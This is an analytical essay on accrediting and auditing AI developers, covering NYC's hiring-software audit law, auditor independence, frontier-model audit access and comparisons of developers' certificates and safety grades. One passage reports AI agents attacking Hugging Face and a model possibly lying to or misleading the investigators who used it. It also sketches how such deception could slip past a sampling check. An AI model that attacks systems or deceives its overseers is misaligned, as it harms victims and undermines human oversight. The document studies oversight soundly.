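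In the United States, state inspectors examine most hospitals that have no private accreditor. Comparisons of accredited and unaccredited American hospitals therefore show whether private accreditation works better than public inspection, and a finding of no difference would not mean that inspection is useless. An unaccredited AI developer may face no inspection at all, so accreditation could make more difference for AI developers than for hospitals.

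### Certificates without practice

These studies estimate average effects, but certified organisations differ in how closely they follow the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), Aravind and Christmann found that ISO 14001-certified firms that had invested little in maintaining and updating their environmental management systems did not perform significantly differently from firms that had never adopted the standard.

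This could help explain why studies of the same certificate disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 certified firms use their systems every day and cut pollution by 20 percent, while the other 40 only keep up the paperwork and cut nothing. The average reduction is 12 percent. If more lenient certifiers then admit another 100 firms that only do the paperwork, the average falls to 6 percent, although the original 60 still cut pollution by 20 percent. Lenient certification could therefore make a standard look less effective than it is for the firms that follow it.

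Aravind and Christmann's comparison has its own selection problem, because firms also choose how seriously to take a standard. Well-run firms may implement it thoroughly, and might have polluted less without it. The lack of a significant difference for firms that implemented it less thoroughly shows that holding a certificate is a poor measure of practice, but it does not prove that their certificates had no effect.

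An AI developer could have the same problem with a rule that requires safety tests before every release. Engineers facing a deadline might run a shortened version and complete the records afterwards. An auditor who reads the records once a year would probably approve them. An auditor who interviewed the engineers, or compared the test dates with the release date, would be more likely to notice.

### Organisations left outside

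Researchers know less about how organisations without accreditation respond. They may improve, close, look for less demanding customers, find a more lenient accreditor or stay small enough to avoid the rules.

The best evidence of improvement comes from the chemical industry. King and Lenox compared how much firms cut their toxic emissions each year before and after the Responsible Care programme began, with three years of data from before it. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and neighbours to the firms that had not joined. A scheme could therefore improve the behaviour of non-members even if it changed its members very little.

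The size of this contrast depends on whether one counts companies or plants. When King and Lenox counted plants, the increase was about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. They had no other industry for comparison, so anything else that changed around 1990 could have produced the increase. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Both could have occurred without Responsible Care, although the programme may have directed some of the pressure.

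Organisations that cannot or will not meet a standard may close. Uncertified companies in Levine and Toffel's sample closed more often than those with ISO 9001. Some may have lost customers to certified rivals, but others may already have been too weak to afford a certificate. The Kenyan trial is stronger evidence because it was randomised. In that trial, new or reopened unlicensed clinics replaced those that closed.

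The clinics' survival also shows that an unaccredited market can last as long as enough customers accept it. Large buyers can shrink that market. Potoski and Prakash report that Ford had begun to require its suppliers to have ISO 14001 certificates. A supplier that refused would have to sell to someone else, but Potoski and Prakash did not trace what such suppliers did. If hospitals and governments bought only from accredited AI developers, unaccredited developers could concentrate on selling to consumers or in countries with fewer requirements. The accredited market would then become safer partly because the riskier systems had moved elsewhere.

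The clearest evidence that people look for a more lenient assessor is still from New York, where drivers whose cars failed an emissions test were less likely to return to the same garage. Hospitals can change accreditor too, and if those that wanted an easier inspection had moved from the Joint Commission to its rival DNV, their patients might have fared worse. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by each organisation on 24 measures and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure, which favoured the Joint Commission. If the measures were independent and the groups did not really differ, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in three. The comparison therefore gives little sign that DNV's hospitals are less safe. However, it is weak evidence that the two accreditors are equally strict,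 because a lenient accreditor's hospitals could have good results if they were better to begin with.

#### Staying below the threshold

Some organisations can avoid a rule by staying below its thresholds. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will train their models just below the computing threshold, or organise their business to stay below the revenue threshold. The Illinois audit bill, SB 315, uses the same revenue threshold.

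Developers that expect to land just above a threshold should be the most tempted to stay under it. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could avoid the duties by cutting its computation by about 9 percent, which might hardly affect the model. One that planned to use ten times the limit would have to cut 90 percent. The revenue threshold works in a similar way. If compliance costs $2 million a year and a company keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, it would give up at most $20 million of revenue to avoid the duties. Only companies that expected revenue between $500 million and $520 million would therefore limit it. The best-known developers earn far more than that, so the revenue threshold is more likely to affect a growing company than one of today's leaders.

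Economists can test for this behaviour by counting organisations on each side of a threshold. If 60 companies had revenue of $480 million to $500 million and only 15 had $500 million to $520 million, normal variation in size would be unlikely to explain the drop. But the companies might have changed their accounts rather than their business. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, far too few for this test. Officials could instead look at individual cases, such as a developer that repeatedly trains models just under the limit.

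Reporting thresholds also limit which organisations researchers can observe. The register that King and Lenox used covers only plants that have at least ten full-time employees and handle enough of a listed chemical. A plant that falls below either threshold can disappear from the data, whether it has become cleaner or only smaller. This gap matters little for their study because the register still covered more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production. It could matter more for AI if developers built capable models with too little computing power to reach a reporting threshold.

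### How the size of the gap changes the choice

A larger gap between accredited and unaccredited organisations gives those outside a scheme more reason both to improve and to get the certificate without improving. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how often someone exposes certified organisations that don't follow the required practices.

Consider 100 developers for which real compliance would cost different amounts, spread evenly from nothing to $10 million. Any of them could instead spend $1 million on documents good enough to satisfy an auditor. If someone exposes this paper compliance, the developer loses the whole benefit of accreditation. Each developer picks the most profitable of three options:

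- real compliance, which earns the gap minus the cost of complying;
- paper compliance, which earns the gap multiplied by the chance of escaping exposure, minus $1 million;
- no accreditation, which earns nothing.

| Size of the gap | Chance of exposure | Real compliance | Paper compliance | No accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| $2 million | 25% | 15 | 85 | 0 |
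| $8 million | 25% | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| $1 million | 75% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| $2 million | 75% | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| $8 million | 75% | 70 | 30 | 0 |

When exposure is unlikely, raising the gap from $1 million to $8 million triples the number of developers that really comply, but it also creates 70 misleading certificates. When exposure is likely, the same increase raises real compliance from 10 developers to 70. The remaining 30 still choose paper compliance, because for an $8 million reward a one in four chance of escaping exposure is worth taking.

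A larger gap also gives a developer more to lose from exposure, so at the lower chance of exposure, the number of developers complying only on paper falls from 85 to 70 as the gap grows from $2 million to $8 million. The deterrent disappears if an exposed developer can quickly get certified elsewhere, which is easier with several accreditors or certifiers that do not share information.

A larger gap has no benefit if a certifier is so lenient that nobody ever exposes its clients. Whether the gap was $2 million or $8 million, only the ten developers that can comply for less than $1 million would do so, and the other 90 would buy the paperwork. A government that plans to reward accreditation with contracts or legal protection would therefore do better to get back-checks working first.

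The example assumes that accreditation is worth the same to every developer. Responsible Care suggests otherwise, since dirtier chemical firms were more likely to belong. If AI developers with weak safety practices also have the most to gain from a certificate, a larger gap may first attract those for which real compliance costs the most.

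## The record of AI auditors and AI developers so far

New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023, so more is known about audits under that law than about audits of the most advanced models. The evidence on advanced models consists mainly of a few investigations, auditors' own statements and the grades that one organisation gives developers.

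### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and notices to applicants. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post the report on its website.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the report.

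Auditors therefore cannot compete by lowering a pass mark, but they still have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as if they were looking for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, with only 11 employers publishing both.

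Most employers may not have been breaking the law, because each one decides whether the law applies to it. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

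The compliance rate is therefore unknown. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean 90 percent had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the count began.

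Selective publication could explain the contrast. If 60 of 100 audits were favourable, and employers posted 90 percent of the favourable reports but only 5 percent of the others, the public would see 54 favourable reports and two unfavourable ones. About 96 percent of the published reports would then be favourable, even if no auditor had been lenient. However, Wright and colleagues could not rule out inaccurate audits.

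Employers had a financial reason to keep bad results private. The fine for not complying is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published report showing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer with a bad audit could therefore be worse off complying than keeping quiet, whereas accreditation is supposed to make compliance the better choice. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

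#### The state comptroller's audit

New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's complaint handling and its inaccurate checks on employers.

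The state comptroller's auditors repeated the city's checks on 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They were checking the regulator's work rather than the private auditors'. The state auditors also could not be sure which tools the law covered, so the 17 cases are not confirmed violations. But the two teams disagreed about at least 16 of the 32 companies, too many to blame on a few borderline cases.

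Complaints were a poor substitute for inspections. The city received only two complaints, and its staff correctly handled only three of the comptroller's 12 test calls, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know about. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

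New York's experience shows that companies can weaken an audit law without finding a lenient auditor. They can decide that the law does not apply to them, or commission an honest audit and hide the result, and accrediting the auditors would not prevent either.

### Access to advanced models

Auditors of advanced models usually need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

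"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even a diligent auditor may therefore miss a deliberate fraud, as the certifier of PIP's breast implants did.

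Confidentiality is one reason for developers to refuse access, but technical methods can reduce the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the organisation where Brundage works. The test brought AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model together inside a secure computing environment, after both parties had approved the code. Google could not see the questions, so it could not prepare the model for them, and AVERI could not copy the model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

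AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The method protected the test from Google and the model from AVERI, but it left customers with no result to compare with another developer's. Even an auditor with good access can have little effect on the public's choices if its results stay confidential.

#### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, depended in a different way on the company it was investigating. It was examining how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI provided for its own models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

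The investigation took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them or misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

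Free credits are less troubling than a cash fee of the same size, because METR could not use them to pay salaries. They may also have cost OpenAI much less than $400,000. But without them, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or read far fewer messages. A company can influence an inquiry by deciding how much evidence the investigator can afford to examine, even if it never asks for a favourable conclusion.

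The reliance on OpenAI's model is easier to fix. People, or a model from another developer, could read a random sample of the messages and compare their conclusions with GPT-5.6 Sol's. If GPT-5.6 Sol had misdescribed 5 percent of the messages, a sample of 700 would contain about 35 of its errors. This check would work less well if the model had described each message correctly but misled investigators about how the messages fitted together.

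#### Pressure to stay on good terms

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that other evaluators told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registration law, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

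These statements are credible because evaluators gain little by casting doubt on their own independence. But they are evidence only that evaluators face pressure, since neither Saurous nor Bauer-Kahan identified a finding that an evaluator had softened. Repeat measurements in Gujarat showed how inaccurate auditors' reports were, but nobody has published a comparable check of evaluations of advanced AI.

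Evaluators' dependence on access also limits what changing who pays them can achieve. Even if a public fund paid an evaluator's salaries, the developer could still refuse to let the evaluator see its next model. The funding pool that Anthropic has suggested would therefore need to include a right of access. CalMatters reports that the expert panel advising California's governor has since recommended that the state itself consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four members, had proposed regulatory markets in which developers would choose their regulators.

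The European Union's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, depends less on developers' goodwill. It can alert the European Commission to a serious risk from a general-purpose model, which allows the Commission to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of its members support the request. The panel does not certify anyone, but a developer cannot avoid an investigation by declining to sign a contract with it.

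#### The evaluators' letter

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged the most advanced AI companies to use evaluators that have full editorial control and that disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

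An evaluator with editorial control can stop a developer from rewriting its report, but it may still tone the report down in order to be invited back. Giving several groups access addresses this problem more directly. Suppose one group finds a dangerous flaw and leaves it out of its report. If two other groups each have an independent 60 percent chance of finding the flaw, and both publish what they find, at least one of them will expose it with a probability of 84 percent. The first group therefore risks its reputation by omitting the flaw.

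As with competing certifiers, more auditors help only if they all examine the same system and publish their results. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others could judge their work.

#### Who would accredit the evaluators

Evaluators need to be competent as well as independent, and some test partners misconfigured their evaluations in 2026. An accreditor that watches evaluators at work should be better at catching incompetence than leniency, as accreditors of certifiers are.

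Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want evaluators and others in the field to establish an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms. The paper's summary does not say whether one would oversee the other. If both could accredit the same auditors independently, auditors could choose between two accreditors from the start.

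Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and AVERI. These organisations would gain from wider use of audits and from accreditation rules that kept newcomers out. But the paper proposes rules that would restrict them, including waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

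### Certificates and signatures among developers

Developers can currently distinguish themselves in two main ways, by obtaining an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code's voluntary rules on transparency, copyright, and safety and security help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign commit to following the code, but they do not have to pass an audit to sign.

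Anthropic has held an accredited certificate since January 2025. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one in November 2024 for four AI services, and says that its certifier found no problems at the first follow-up audit in November 2025. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification* that IBM has an accredited certificate for the management system behind its Granite models. Microsoft says that it is certified for two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

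OpenAI may well have an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a customer could not confirm it from two of the company's own pages. *Security & privacy* says that OpenAI maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products, and displays a "Certified" badge, but names neither a certifier nor an accreditor. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists three other audit programmes for OpenAI's enterprise products but not ISO/IEC 42001.

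OpenAI's security page also lists certificates, audits and a self-assessment under the heading "Our accreditations", although none of them is accreditation in the strict sense. A customer who took the heading literally could give the self-assessment, a questionnaire that OpenAI completed, the same weight as an outside audit.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in its safety framework as a standard that it evaluates in annual reviews, according to xAI (2026). That does not amount to certification. In a public security registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a security questionnaire, while Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows ISO/IEC 42001.

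Far more of the leading developers have signed the EU code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list either. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the AI Act, so they differ less from the signatories than it may appear.

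### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI safety, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported the December 2025 results, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the next ones. Scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. "Not established" means the developer may or may not hold a certificate.

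| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU code | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accredited | All | Top three | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Claimed; certifier not named | All | Top three | 2nd (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | All | Top three | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | Not established | None | 6th | 4th |
| Z.ai | Not established | None | 5th | 5th or 6th |
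| Alibaba | Not established | None | 8th | 5th or 6th |
| xAI | Not established | Safety chapter | 4th | 7th (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not established | None | 7th | 8th (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not established | All | Not graded | 9th |

The top three companies signed the whole code, but so did Mistral, which came last. In the summer of 2026, the four full signatories had an average rank of 3.75, and the other five averaged 6. If signing had no connection with rank, the four signatories would average 3.75 or better about one time in seven. Among the companies in both editions, Meta rose two places without signing, and xAI fell three places after signing the safety chapter.

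Signatories and non-signatories have also retreated in similar ways. The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of these companies had signed the whole code and one had refused. Anthropic also held an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that standard governs how a company manages its policies and lets it change what they say, so the change need not mean that its certifier failed.

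Some developers' actions fit what they signed, but signing may not have caused them. xAI's framework of June 2026 uses terms from the code's safety chapter, the only chapter xAI signed. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so xAI might have published one anyway. OpenAI led the index's risk assessment category, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers, but it could have invited them for its own reasons.

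These comparisons cannot show that certificates or signatures caused any difference. Both editions of the index appeared after the companies signed the code in 2025 and after Anthropic gained its certificate, so they contain no grades from before those events. Selection is also likely, because a developer that already has most of the required procedures can obtain a certificate more cheaply than one starting from nothing. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it said that the certificate built on existing work, including a safety policy it had already published.

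The grades also depend partly on disclosure, and only five of the eight companies graded in December 2025 answered the survey. A developer that signs the code may publish more documents and earn a better grade without making its models safer. A secretive developer may have good safeguards that the panel cannot see. As eWeek notes, the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

Both sets of grades come from the same organisation, so they do not independently confirm each other. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune that a lack of regulation was to blame for the poor results. Experts with other priorities might weigh the categories differently. A developer's rank can also change because its competitors improve or decline, so Meta could have risen one place only because xAI fell.

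### Data for a direct study

The New York researchers counted published audits, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies. Neither measured whether some AI accreditors are stricter than others, and neither compared developers' behaviour before and after accreditation. Brundage and colleagues call for funding to analyse the quality of audits and auditors and publish the results. A direct study would need five kinds of records.

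| Record | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| Every audit attempt, including abandoned ones | How many tries a developer needed, and each certifier's true pass rate |
| Every failure, with the reasons | Whether developers fixed the problem before they passed |
| Every change of auditor or certifier | Whether developers leave after criticism and then pass elsewhere |
| Back-checks of audits chosen at random | How often each auditor, and each accreditor's auditors, missed serious problems |
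| Incidents, from well before the first application | Whether conduct changed after accreditation |

Officials would first need to list developers and record which ones a scheme covers, which claim an exemption and which never apply. New York shows that a count of published audits means little if nobody knows who should have had one. Without a record of the developers that never apply, researchers could not study how accreditation affects those outside the scheme.

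Records of which developers failed audits and changed auditors are useful only with back-checks. Suppose 100 developers fail an audit. Thirty switch auditors, and 24 of them (80 percent) pass the next audit. The other 70 keep their auditor, and 35 (50 percent) pass. The new auditors may be more lenient, or the developers that switched may have fixed more of their problems. If back-checks find serious faults at eight of the 24 that passed after switching, but at only four of the 35 that passed after staying, leniency becomes the more likely explanation.

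Comparing accreditors would take many more back-checks. If certifiers under one accreditor wrongly passed 10 percent of the clients they approved, and certifiers under another wrongly passed 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 back-checks per accreditor for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Samples that large may become possible for ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as their number grows. There are too few developers of the most advanced models for this method, so researchers would have to study each one in detail or ask several auditors to examine the same model.

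A developer preparing for accreditation may get better at noticing incidents, so its reported incidents could rise even as actual incidents fall. Suppose it has ten incidents a year and detects 40 percent of them, so it reports four. Accreditation reduces the actual number to eight, but the developer now detects 80 percent and reports 6.4 on average. Actual incidents have fallen by a fifth, while reported incidents have risen by 60 percent. Researchers would therefore also need records of incidents that customers, security researchers or officials discovered independently, and would have to start collecting them before the developer began preparing for its first audit.
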